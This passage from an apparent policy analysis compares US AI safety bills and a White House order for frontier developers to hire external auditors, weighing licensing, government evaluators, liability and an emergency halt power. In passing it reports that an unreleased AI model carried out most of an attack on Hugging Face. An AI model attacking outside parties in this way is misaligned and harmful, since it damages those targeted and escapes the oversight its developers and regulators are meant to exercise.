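- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and would rely on independent organisations to test models.
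- The MONITOR Act would also use independent testers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the criticisms of Amodei's plan. Its evaluators would work for the government, which addresses much of Karpf's worry about who pays them. They would test models before internal use as well as before release. A licence required only for release would not have covered the model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face, because that model was unreleased. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

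Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers. For anyone who accepts that forecast, most of the bill's value lies in the power it creates to order an emergency halt to a model, which would be available almost immediately. Eighteen months is a reasonable time to set up a regulator for someone who expects the danger in the 2030s. The bill may not pass. It has one Republican backer, and in September President Trump rejected calls for more AI regulation, arguing that existing law could deal with the problem.

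Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That could bring auditors into the companies more than a year before the SAFE AI Act would, but the companies would be hiring their own. In September, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups had asked the Senate to require independent audits, arguing that companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go.
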